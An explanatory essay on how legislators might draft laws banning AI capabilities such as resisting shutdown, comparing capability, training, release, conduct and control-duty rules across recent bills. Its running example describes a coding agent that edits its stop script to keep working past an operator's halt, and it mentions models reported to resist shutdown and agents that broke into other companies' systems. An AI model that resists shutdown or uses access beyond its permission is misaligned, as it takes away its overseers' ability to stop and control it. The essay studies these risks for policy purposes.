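# Writing a Statute That Bans an AI Capability, Such as Resisting Shutdown

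## What a capability ban is and why shutdown is the test case

A capability ban is a law that forbids people to make, have or supply an artificial intelligence (AI) system because of what the system can do, whether or not it has done harm. American legislators began to propose such laws in 2026, and one of the abilities they want to forbid is shutdown resistance, meaning action by an AI system that prevents, delays or undoes an authorised instruction to stop it. Whether a legislature can forbid an AI system for being able to resist shutdown, and whom such a law would bind, depends partly on constitutional and criminal law. It also depends partly on how AI systems get their abilities, which differs from how a manufacturer gives a gun or a lock pick its function.

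### Models, training and agents

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The rest of the program is short. It takes an input, such as a passage of text, uses the weights to do arithmetic on it, and produces an output, usually the next fragment of text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. These are called open-weight models.

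Software sets a model's weights during a training run. It starts with random numbers, has the model predict pieces of a very large collection of text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips. The total number of arithmetic operations is the run's compute, and some proposed laws apply only above a set amount of it. Engineers don't program in abilities such as translating Dutch or rewriting a configuration file. The developer finds out what the model can do by testing it afterwards. A company can therefore have a system with a banned ability that it didn't want and, for a while, doesn't know about.

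Fine-tuning is further training that starts from finished weights and uses far fewer examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. It can strengthen an ability, or train a model not to display an ability without removing it, in which case later fine-tuning may bring the ability back. The person who does that later fine-tuning, known in regulation as the downstream modifier, often has no connection to the original developer. A ban has to specify which of them is responsible for the result.

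A model by itself only produces output. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to software that acts on that output. The model produces a command, the software runs it on a computer and feeds the result back as new input, and this repeats until the task ends. The same model can therefore be harmless in a chat window but able to delete files on a company's server, depending on its tools and permissions.

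### Capability, propensity and conduct

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on one of its servers. The operator halts the agent by running a small program called the stop script. The script is on the same server, in a folder whose files the agent has permission to edit.

A capability is what a system can do when someone tries to get it to do so. Testers find one when they tell an agent to disable its stop script and it does. A propensity is how often a system does something in given conditions without anyone asking for it. To measure one, testers give the agent an ordinary programming job and mention that the operator will halt it at noon. In 3 runs out of 100 (the figures are invented), the agent edits the script and keeps working past noon. Conduct is what a system actually does in real use, such as rewriting the script at ten to twelve on a customer's job, so that the operator's command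 at noon has no effect.

Each of these needs a different kind of proof. An investigator would look for evidence of Tuesday's event in the server logs. A propensity is a rate, and it applies to the conditions in which the testers measured it. If they reword the instructions, a rate of 3 in 100 may become 0 or 40 in 100. Even a low rate can matter when an agent runs often. If an agent disables its stop script once in a million runs and customers start ten million runs a day, it will disable the script about ten times a day.

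A ban on capability covers the most systems. In the example, the testers have shown only that the agent can edit a text file when told to, which any competent coding agent with the same permission could do. If the company withdraws the permission, the agent can no longer disable that script, even though its weights haven't changed. Read literally, a law against "AI systems capable of disabling a stop command" would cover a great many useful programs that have never disabled anything unasked, and whether it covered a particular program could depend on a folder setting. The words "capable of" make the law much broader than a drafter would need to address Tuesday's event.

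There is still a serious reason to want the wider law, because a rule against conduct is not broken until an operator's shutdown command fails, and with a sufficiently powerful system, that may be too late for the rule to help. Supporters and opponents of capability bans disagree mainly about whether this reason justifies the extra breadth.

### The parts of a prohibition

After drafters choose what to forbid, they still have to write most of the statute. A one-sentence ban might read, "No person shall knowingly develop or deploy an AI system capable of resisting shutdown, except in a licensed laboratory, under penalty of a fine."

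The sentence forbids developing or deploying a system with that ability. A drafter could add possessing, funding or publishing, but each addition would cover more people. Banning possession, for example, would cover everyone who had downloaded a model with that ability and open weights. "Knowingly" is the mental element, meaning what the accused must have known, intended or disregarded for the act to be an offence. The accused is a human being or a company, never the machine. "No person" means that the ban applies to everyone. The sentence ends with an exception and a penalty.

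These parts depend on one another, and two American bills of 2026 set them very differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, would create a control duty, a requirement that the developer keep the means to stop its system, rather than banning an ability. It would bind only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, and it exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. Civil penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day where a company defies an emergency order. The bill has no mental element, and the regulator would consider a company's culpability only when setting the amount of the penalty. Omitting a mental element is tolerable in a law that binds a few rich firms and sends nobody to prison. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative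 Greg Casar would bind every "person or entity" and carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. With that reach and that penalty, the mental element matters a great deal. For certain provisions it is recklessness, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports.

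### How shutdown became a proposed legal line

The idea predates the bills and began as a duty on people. In 2018 the Universal Guidelines for AI included a "termination principle", which requires whoever can no longer ensure meaningful human control over an AI system to shut it down, but does not address what the system is able to do. Hundreds of experts and dozens of civil society groups supported the declaration.

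Language about abilities began with "red lines", limits that no developer or state should cross whatever the benefit. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, produced a list of five in Beijing. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception. Resisting shutdown is not on the list. The nearest entries are power seeking, since a system that keeps itself running keeps its influence, and deception, since an operator who misunderstands a system may not think to stop it.

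The five lines mix categories that a statute has to keep apart. The line on copying restricts a capability: no system "should be able to" copy itself without human approval. The line on power seeking restricts conduct. No system "should take actions" to increase its power unduly, so a system that could seize power but never tried would not cross the line. The line on deception covers both propensity and capability, because it concerns systems able to mislead their designers consistently about their "likelihood or capability" to cross the other lines. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the Beijing meeting, describes a proposal to prohibit the development of systems that can replicate, improve, seek power or deceive. That wording changes the line on power seeking from a rule about actions into a rule about abilities.

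The scientists were not writing a statute, so it would be unfair to hold this against them. They called for methods to "operationalize" the lines before systems came near to crossing them, and for governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. They also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the group's meeting in Venice later in 2024, proposed making this a legal duty by requiring developers of the most advanced systems to satisfy their own national authorities. The burden is far harder to meet for a line about abilities, where a developer would have to prove that something cannot happen, than for a line about actions, where it could try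 to show that the system behaves well.

Shutdown joined the red lines through a campaign that opened in September 2025, at the start of that year's United Nations General Assembly. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed at the launch. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 but endorses no particular line. The organisers give examples in a list of questions and answers, revised since the launch, and sort them into AI uses and AI behaviours. They explain "behaviors" as "what the AI systems can do", so they use a word for conduct to mean capability.

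One of the examples turns the termination principle of 2018, a duty to switch off a runaway system, into a ban on developing AI systems that nobody can immediately terminate once meaningful human control is lost. The neighbouring examples ban developing or deploying systems that can replicate themselves without authorisation, deploying systems that help with weapons of mass destruction, and the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. A laboratory could therefore build such a cyber agent and keep it locked up without breaking any of the listed bans, but building an unstoppable system would break one even if the laboratory kept it locked up.

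By then the campaign's supporters could also point to evidence. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites models that had "even resisted shutdown or modification". In the summer of 2026 several developers admitted that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. In September Sanders and Casar announced a ban that, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would extend to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Britain also have a bill against superintelligent AI.

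### Why shutdown attracts drafters, and why it may mislead them

Shutdown is an appealing test case partly because it sounds specific. No one can apply a ban on "superintelligence" without a theory of intelligence, or a ban on "undue" power seeking without a standard for how much is acceptable. But a jury can understand whether a system stopped when someone ordered it to.

Other safeguards also depend on being able to shut a system down. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could order a company to cut off users, suspend an account or halt a system after a dangerous incident, but those orders would be useless if the company's own command to the system failed. The same is true of a court injunction, or a developer's private promise to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A legislator who can get only one capability banned therefore has good reason to choose resisting shutdown,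 because it would defeat the remedies for all the others.

The phrase covers several properties, and a system can have one without another. If thousands of people have copied a model with open weights to their own machines, nobody can immediately terminate it. It then violates the termination principle as the Global Call's organisers now word it, even if it has never interfered with an instruction and has no tools to do so. The coding agent with the stop script can subvert a shutdown command, but a ban on systems that nobody can terminate would not cover it, because the company can still cut the power to the server.

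The AI Kill Switch Act counts several kinds of events as a "covered incident". One is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The text does not specify who interferes, so an employee would qualify as well as a model. Another is a system's concealment of an ability or an action from a shutdown mechanism, which can happen when nobody has ordered a stop. A third is a system's subversion of the mechanism. This breadth does little harm in a reporting duty, because the worst outcome is an unnecessary report. In a criminal ban on possession, each meaning would criminalize a different group of people. A student who downloads a coding model and lets it edit files on a laptop, including the stop script, may have assembled a system with the forbidden ability in an afternoon.

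## Choosing whether to forbid the capability, the training, the release or the conduct

Whether the student with the laptop has broken the law depends on which stage of a system's life the statute regulates. A capability ban applies as soon as the student has a system with the forbidden ability. A training ban forbids training runs above a set amount of computation or with a stated purpose, so it doesn't affect the student, who trained nothing. A release ban lets people create a system that fails some condition but forbids them to sell, deploy or publish it, so it would apply only if the student put the program online. A conduct rule imposes liability for what a system or its operator did, so it wouldn't apply until a stop command failed. A control duty requires the person responsible to be able to stop the system, which the student can do with the laptop's power button.

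### The timing problem

Before a company trains a large model, it knows its computing budget, its training data and what it wants the model to do, but it doesn't know everything the model will be able to do. For example, a company might finish training a model in June and find in July, when its testers tell the model to disable a stop command, that the model can do it.

If the law forbids anyone to have a system with that ability, the company has been breaking it since some unknown day in the spring. The company did the same things that spring as it would have done to build a lawful model, so no lawyer could have told it to stop.

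Adding the word "knowingly" makes the law fairer but discourages testing. A company becomes liable on the day its testers report that a model has the ability, while a company that never runs the test never acquires the knowledge, so the law would favour the least careful laboratory. A drafter can reduce this effect with a safe harbour, a provision that protects developers from liability if they follow stated steps. A developer who finds the ability might have 30 days to report it, secure the weights, and remove or contain the ability. Discovering the ability would then oblige the developer to act but would not make it guilty, so the law would no longer quite be a ban on having the capability.

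A training ban avoids the problem by limiting computation, which the developer can calculate in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. The researchers write that they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities beforehand.

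The drawback is that the ban also covers harmless models. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and by its drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed that figure by mid-2025. Nobody claims that any of them is a superintelligence. The drafters deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, partly to allow for improvements in training methods.

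The same draft would also let inspectors find worrying abilities sooner. During the medium-sized training runs it would allow, they could demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if they saw such abilities. A domestic statute could do the same, so that the developer's offence would be disobeying the order, which it can avoid, rather than owning a model with abilities it didn't expect.

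### Forbidding the capability

A capability ban is attractive because it targets what people fear, whatever the size of the model. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) rejected a California bill that covered only very large models, warning that smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. A law defined by capability would cover those too.

An investigator proves a breach of a capability ban by obtaining the system, giving it tools, telling it to disable a stop command and recording what happens. The defence will reply that the investigator supplied the tools and that the accused never ran the model with them. Firms could use the same argument to avoid the law by dividing the work. If one firm publishes the weights, another sells the software that turns the model into an agent, and a customer sets the file permissions, each can say that it never supplied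 a system able to disable anything. A developer could also avoid the law by not testing for the capability, or by testing too weakly to find it.

MIRI's draft shows how much harder a violation is to prove when the definition is more ambitious. Its first article is a capability ban that forbids states to develop artificial superintelligence, defined as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can run that test, the draft adds a presumption that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Governments might accept such a rule among themselves as grounds for sanctions. An American criminal statute could hardly copy it, because the prosecution has to prove intent and the legislature can't simply assume it.

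### Forbidding the training

Most proposed training bans set limits by the number of computing operations used. The idea goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which took some of its principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Under the MIRI draft, states would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 would need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect, since many of those models have open weights, which no government can recall.

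Scher and colleagues chose these numbers so that they could be enforced. Sixteen H100 chips, the kind laboratories use for this work, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full capacity, they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The draft would therefore let people keep up to sixteen such chips unmonitored and require larger clusters to be in declared buildings. Investigators could prove a breach from chip records, power use and training code without examining the finished model.

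A developer could evade the limit by training more efficiently. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, and training it would then need no permission. A single invention can also cut the requirement sharply. According to the same research, the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, even though the paper calls such a restriction "controversial and normally a bad idea". If a legislature copied only the compute limit, its ban would weaken every year unless someone kept lowering the limit.

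A drafter can instead forbid training for a stated purpose. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have made it a Class A felony to "knowingly train artificial intelligence to" do any of eight things. The list includes encouraging suicide or criminal homicide, but also providing emotional support, acting as a companion and simulating a human being. Anyone harmed could also have sued for actual damages or a fixed $150,000. A court could have ordered the defendant to retrain the system and to stop running it until it was corrected.

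This seems to solve the timing problem, because developers know their own purposes before they start. But much depends on the word "to", which could mean that the developer aimed at the result or only knew that it would follow. The Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR) took something like the wider reading in its *Research Plan* (2026), which described the offence as training an AI in a way that "might cause" one of the harms. On that reading, a company that trains a general assistant on ordinary conversation could be committing the offence, because it knows that some users will find the result comforting. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that the bill would make core features of virtually every major chatbot felonies. The bill's definition of "train" also covered anyone who develops a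 language model knowing that it will be used to teach the system in question.

On the narrower reading, prosecutors would need instructions, design documents or a choice of training data that showed the developer's aim, and a developer could escape liability by writing nothing down. A purpose ban would also work badly for shutdown resistance because few companies set out to build a product that ignores its operator. The people most likely to train a model to resist shutdown on purpose are safety researchers who want to study the behavior. The law would convict those researchers but not a company whose model learned to resist shutdown as a side effect of learning to finish tasks.

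Tennessee didn't enact the felony. LegiList's *SB 1493* records that on April 23, 2026 the Senate replaced the whole text with an advisory council, and the House then replaced the council with a study by TACIR, due by January 31, 2027. The Senate accepted the study the same day by 26 votes to 4, according to FastDemocracy, and the governor signed the bill on May 22. The only chatbot prohibition the legislature passed that session is much narrower. It says a chatbot may not present itself to the public as able to serve as a qualified mental health professional. Senator Bo Watson still worried, LexBlog reports, that the words "develops or deploys" could make developers liable separately from whoever runs the chatbot.

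### Forbidding the release

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, is the most detailed American bill to ban release. Both houses passed it in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computation to train. Before making such a model available to others, or using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bill also required test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. It prohibited the developer from using or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

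A ban on release is much fairer than a ban on possession, because the developer has the test results before release and can always comply by not releasing the model. The evidence is mostly the developer's own paperwork, and the parties would argue in court about whether the remaining risk was reasonable. The California Legislature listed what would count as a critical harm, such as mass casualties from certain weapons, or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with little oversight in a way that would be a crime for a human. Shutdown resistance isn't on the list. If a model repeatedly disabled its stop script, that would be relevant evidence of risk, but the developer could still release it if critical harm seemed unlikely to follow.

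The penalties were also softer than the prohibition suggests. The attorney general could seek an injunction for any violation, but the main civil penalty, up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation, was available only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For the purpose of financial penalties, the release ban therefore worked largely as a conduct rule.

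Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to basic functions just because a large system performed them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the alternative is to let people develop such systems unsafely and then restrict their use, with no way to enforce the restriction on users or on the systems. Both objections are sound, because a compute threshold is a poor measure of danger and a rule about settings is useless against someone who has already downloaded the weights.

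A more basic objection to release bans is that the dangerous model already exists before release. Someone might steal it, or it might do damage on the company's own network. For this reason, Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system. How much a release ban can reduce these risks depends on how it treats internal use. SB 1047 covered internal use except for training and evaluation, so a company would have had to pass the test before using a new agent to rewrite its own software. A developer could still have interpreted "evaluation" broadly to exempt other internal uses.

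The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would penalise a narrower act, deployment. The developers it covers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who failed to comply and still deployed a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would be fined at least $1 million a day. But Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, reports that to "deploy" means to release the system or give access to it outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use the system internally for years without incurring this fine.

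The bill also leaves out SB 1047's central step. Developers would have to take part in testing before release, but nothing in the summary makes release depend on the result. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that tried to subvert its overseers in every government test. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) likewise says that the bill gives the department no actual power of oversight, but it calls the arrangement a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to grow into a real one. That seems plausible, since the department would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days and update it every year.

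### How disclosure took the place of a ban

New York came close to enacting a release ban. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts the threshold for critical harm at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, the law that followed the failure of SB 1047. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the result as a rewrite based on the California law, with a few additions that legislators won back. The rewrite dropped the deployment ban. Hochul signed the amended text on March 27, 2026, according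 to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

A duty to disclose remains in both New York and California. A New York developer covered by the law must write a safety framework, review it at least once a year, publish information about its models and report critical safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die. Neither law requires outside auditors, though New York's bill originally did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

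Shutdown resistance appears in New York's RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the law's detailed obligations, a new state office with power to make rules, and a definition of catastrophic risk that includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. A large developer must therefore address that possibility in its published plans, but it can comply by honestly stating that its model sometimes evades control.

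Requiring disclosure solves a problem that every kind of ban has. Regulators can't set a sensible limit on shutdown resistance without knowing how often it occurs, and developers currently hold most of that information. Threatening developers with prison because a model can resist shutdown gives them a strong reason to hide that ability, whereas penalizing them only for failing to report it gives them a reason to look for it.

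### Waiting for conduct, or requiring control

A conduct rule for shutdown might make an operator liable when its system prevents an authorised stop. The evidence is in server logs, and useful programs that never block a stop remain lawful. Such a rule covers events like the break-ins that several developers admitted in the summer of 2026.

An operator can evade a ban on conduct by keeping poor logs, or by running the system through a company with no assets. Blame is also hard to assign when one firm trained the model, another modified it and a third gave it permission to edit files. More seriously, liability arises only after a shutdown has failed, which may be too late. Newsom objected to SB 1047 but agreed with its sponsor that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A drafter can make liability arise earlier by attaching it to small events, such as a single blocked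 shutdown command that did no damage.

A control duty starts much earlier. SB 1047 required a developer, before it began training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to write down when it would do so. The developer can know on the day training begins whether it has complied, because the duty concerns its own equipment and staff. An inspector can order a drill and time it. The AI Kill Switch Act takes the same approach.

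The control duty also deals better with the coding agent that can edit its stop script. A capability ban would make the company's system illegal, while a control duty would only require the company to move the script to a machine that the agent can't reach. The California Legislature went further and voted to require operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train or run models. A separate company would then control a second switch, so an agent that disabled its developer's controls would still depend on hardware that the other company could shut down.

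A switch may work in every drill and still fail against a system that has learned to get round it. If drills use only models that don't resist shutdown, the duty mostly produces paperwork. SB 1047 also defined full shutdown to cover only copies "controlled by a developer", so a company could reduce its duty by publishing its weights, since it didn't have to be able to stop the copies that strangers downloaded. To close that gap, a drafter has to make release depend on whether someone can still stop the model afterwards, which is almost never possible with open weights.

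### One model under five rules

Suppose a company plans a coding model that will take 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and that five laws are in force, one of each form. Training runs at a steady pace from March 1 to the end of June, and passes 10^26 operations, the limit in this version of the training ban, around May 1. In July the testers find that the model can disable a stop command when told to. In August the company starts using the model on its own software, and in November it publishes the weights. In December a stranger fine-tunes a copy for a few hundred dollars and connects it to a customer's server. In January the copy blocks the customer's order to stop.

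| Rule | When someone first becomes liable | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Control duty | March, if training starts without a working means of shutdown | The company |
| Training ban | May, when the run passes the limit | The company |
| Capability ban | An unknown day in spring; with "knowingly", the July test | The company, then anyone who downloads a copy |
| Release ban | August if internal use counts, otherwise November | The company |
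| Conduct rule | January, or August if the model blocks a stop inside the company | Whoever operates the system, and the company if the law says so |

None of the five applies to the plan. MIRI's draft treaty would apply, because it requires a report, including the training code and data, before any training run above 10^22 operations begins.

A stranger who downloads a released model and fine-tunes it for a few hundred dollars is the hardest person to fit into any of these laws. The fine-tuning is far below any compute limit, so the training ban doesn't apply. SB 1047 would not have treated the stranger as a developer, because it set a threshold of at least 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning at a cost above $10 million. It did, however, require the original company to consider before release what later modifications might make possible, so the company could be liable at release for a risk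 that the stranger realised only later. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines a developer to include someone who modifies a covered system for commerce. A stranger with a paying customer might therefore have to cooperate with the Department of Energy just as the original company would, while a hobbyist who made the same change would not. A capability ban covers the stranger from the moment of download, but it also covers everyone who downloaded the file and never ran it.

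### Combinations that cover each other's gaps

SB 1047 put a control duty before training and a release ban after testing. This pairing makes sense because each rule applies when the developer has the knowledge it needs to comply. Before training, it knows its own equipment, and after testing, it has the results. If the release ban also covers internal use, the company can't avoid it by using the model only internally. Adding a conduct rule extends the law to third parties and to developers of small models, whom the other two rules don't cover.

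A compute limit does less harm as a trigger for testing than as a ban. If the limit is too low, developers have to test a harmless model, which is a much smaller burden than being forbidden to build it. If it is too high, the law misses dangerous models until someone revises the limit. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to reset its thresholds by 2027 and every year after that.

A statute can also make a capability trigger duties. When testers find that a model can defeat its own shutdown controls, the law might require the developer to report the finding within days, secure the weights, and keep the model out of use until the controls work. The developer would commit an offence only by failing to do these things. This achieves most of what people want from a capability ban while removing the reason not to test. The law would also have to require testing, because a developer who didn't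 test would have no findings to report.

All of these combinations let the model exist, at least until it is tested. A training ban would forbid many harmless systems to prevent one dangerous one, so someone who believes a laboratory can contain the model until the test has little need for such a ban. MIRI's researchers don't believe a laboratory can, because they expect a superintelligent system to defeat any off switch its makers build. If they are right, a control duty gives no protection and a release ban comes too late.

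## How bills now before legislatures write the ban

The sponsors of the two leading American bills hold opposite views on whether a laboratory can contain a dangerous model. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar think the big developers are already losing control, and their bill would make it a crime to build or keep certain systems. Representative Lieu's bill would let companies build the same systems but require the largest companies to be able to switch them off. Both bills depend on a few definitions, some of which cover far more or far less than the sponsors' speeches suggest.

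### Two versions of "superintelligence"

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23 (S. 5493 in the Senate). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system that shows one of six "precursor" characteristics. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

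The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of the main target between the two dates. The earlier definition is in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The later one is in their September 23 press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| Part of the definition | September 3 | September 23 |
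|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that fall short for now | Covered if they "can easily be modified" | Not mentioned |
| Threat to humanity | Able to "plan and execute" its disempowerment | Able to "destroy or disempower" it |
| Threat to the government | "overthrowing or undermining" it | "overthrowing" it |

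The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" probably matters most. AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors published the earlier definition. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does qualify, the earlier definition of superintelligence covered a product that had already been released.

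The later definition avoids that result, but a jury would still have to decide what its terms mean. "Human performance" could mean that of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive, and software surpassed the average adult in many fields long ago. To apply "most domains", the jury would need a list of domains and a way to count them. A model might write better legal briefs than most lawyers but be very bad at scheduling construction work, and the sponsors' definition includes no rule for weighing one against the other.

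Dropping "can easily be modified" narrows the ban but creates a loophole: a company could stop training a model just before it gains the banned capability and let customers add the rest with cheap fine-tuning. Keeping the phrase would make developers answer for what strangers might do to their models, and "easily" would have to separate modifications that cost a few hundred dollars from those that cost a few million. Both documents are summaries, so the bill may keep wording that they leave out. The Associated Press, which received the bill before its release, still reported the phrase about planning and executing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

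In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, objects to a ban that is permanent and that one country adopts alone. No change of wording would satisfy him, though he could accept a pause, even one lasting years. The sponsors kept the ban permanent. They answer the second objection by saying that the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, but American developers would have to stop before any such agreement existed.

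### Six precursors, and the uncertain place of shutdown

Nobody is likely to be prosecuted for building a superintelligence soon, so for now the bill would mainly restrict the precursors it lists. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify a system's own functions.

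The sixth may be resistance to shutdown, but the sponsors' documents are inconsistent. The September 3 release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those nobody could develop or deploy. The one-page summary from the same day and the September 23 release mention resistance to shutdown only in a list of the new department's tasks, as one of the "dangerous capabilities" whose removal the department would supervise.

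The difference is large for a company whose coding agent can edit its own stop script. If subverting shutdown is a precursor, the company breaks the law by having the agent. If it is only an ability for the department to have removed, officials would watch the company remove it, and the company would presumably commit an offence only if it refused to cooperate. The second arrangement is close to the capability trigger that would let developers report what they find without confessing to a crime.

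A prosecutor might not need a shutdown clause. An agent that rewrites the script controlling when it stops is arguably modifying its own functions, and one that reports that it has stopped while it is still running is deceiving a human. But the entries on self-modification and deception also describe much ordinary software. Any coding agent with permission to edit its own settings file can modify its functions in some sense, and any competent language model can write a convincing lie if a novelist asks for one.

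Reason and Roll Call both describe the ban as covering systems that "display" a precursor, and much may depend on what that verb means. A defendant could argue that a model displays an ability only when it uses it, so a model that could disable a stop command but never has would be lawful. The prosecution would answer that several of the listed characteristics are themselves capacities, and that a model displays a capacity whenever a tester can bring it out. The defendant's reading makes the bill nearly a conduct rule, while the prosecution's makes it a full capability ban. A drafter should specify which result is intended and whether an ability brought out in a test counts as displayed.

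### Whether the ban already covers systems in use

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November that the bill would outlaw the systems leading laboratories are developing today. His best evidence is the sponsors' September 23 release, which says that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The first statement nearly repeats the bill's description of a precursor, and the second describes another entry on the list.

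Schlangen concedes that people could argue about what "greatly accelerate" means, but he writes that "automate" has no adverb to dispute. As a debatable case of "great" acceleration, he cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

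The sponsors have a better answer on "automate" than he allows. The bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research, which could mean the whole process, with no people left in it. A court could then decide that a laboratory whose researchers still choose the experiments hasn't automated the process. Casar's press release of September 23 fits that reading, since it describes the danger as AI developing new AI "instead of humans", but a press release is weak evidence of what a statute means.

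"Greatly accelerate" is the harder phrase to defend. It applies even if people remain in charge, and a laboratory that credits AI with most of a doubling in its rate of progress could not easily call the effect small. The objection therefore succeeds for at least one of the two verbs, though perhaps not the one Schlangen prefers.

The sponsors may not regard this as a mistake. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops AI. He told reporters that it wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reports. Those two aims are hard to combine in one statute, because the model that summarises medical papers is often the same model that writes training code, and fine-tuning may hide the second ability without removing it.

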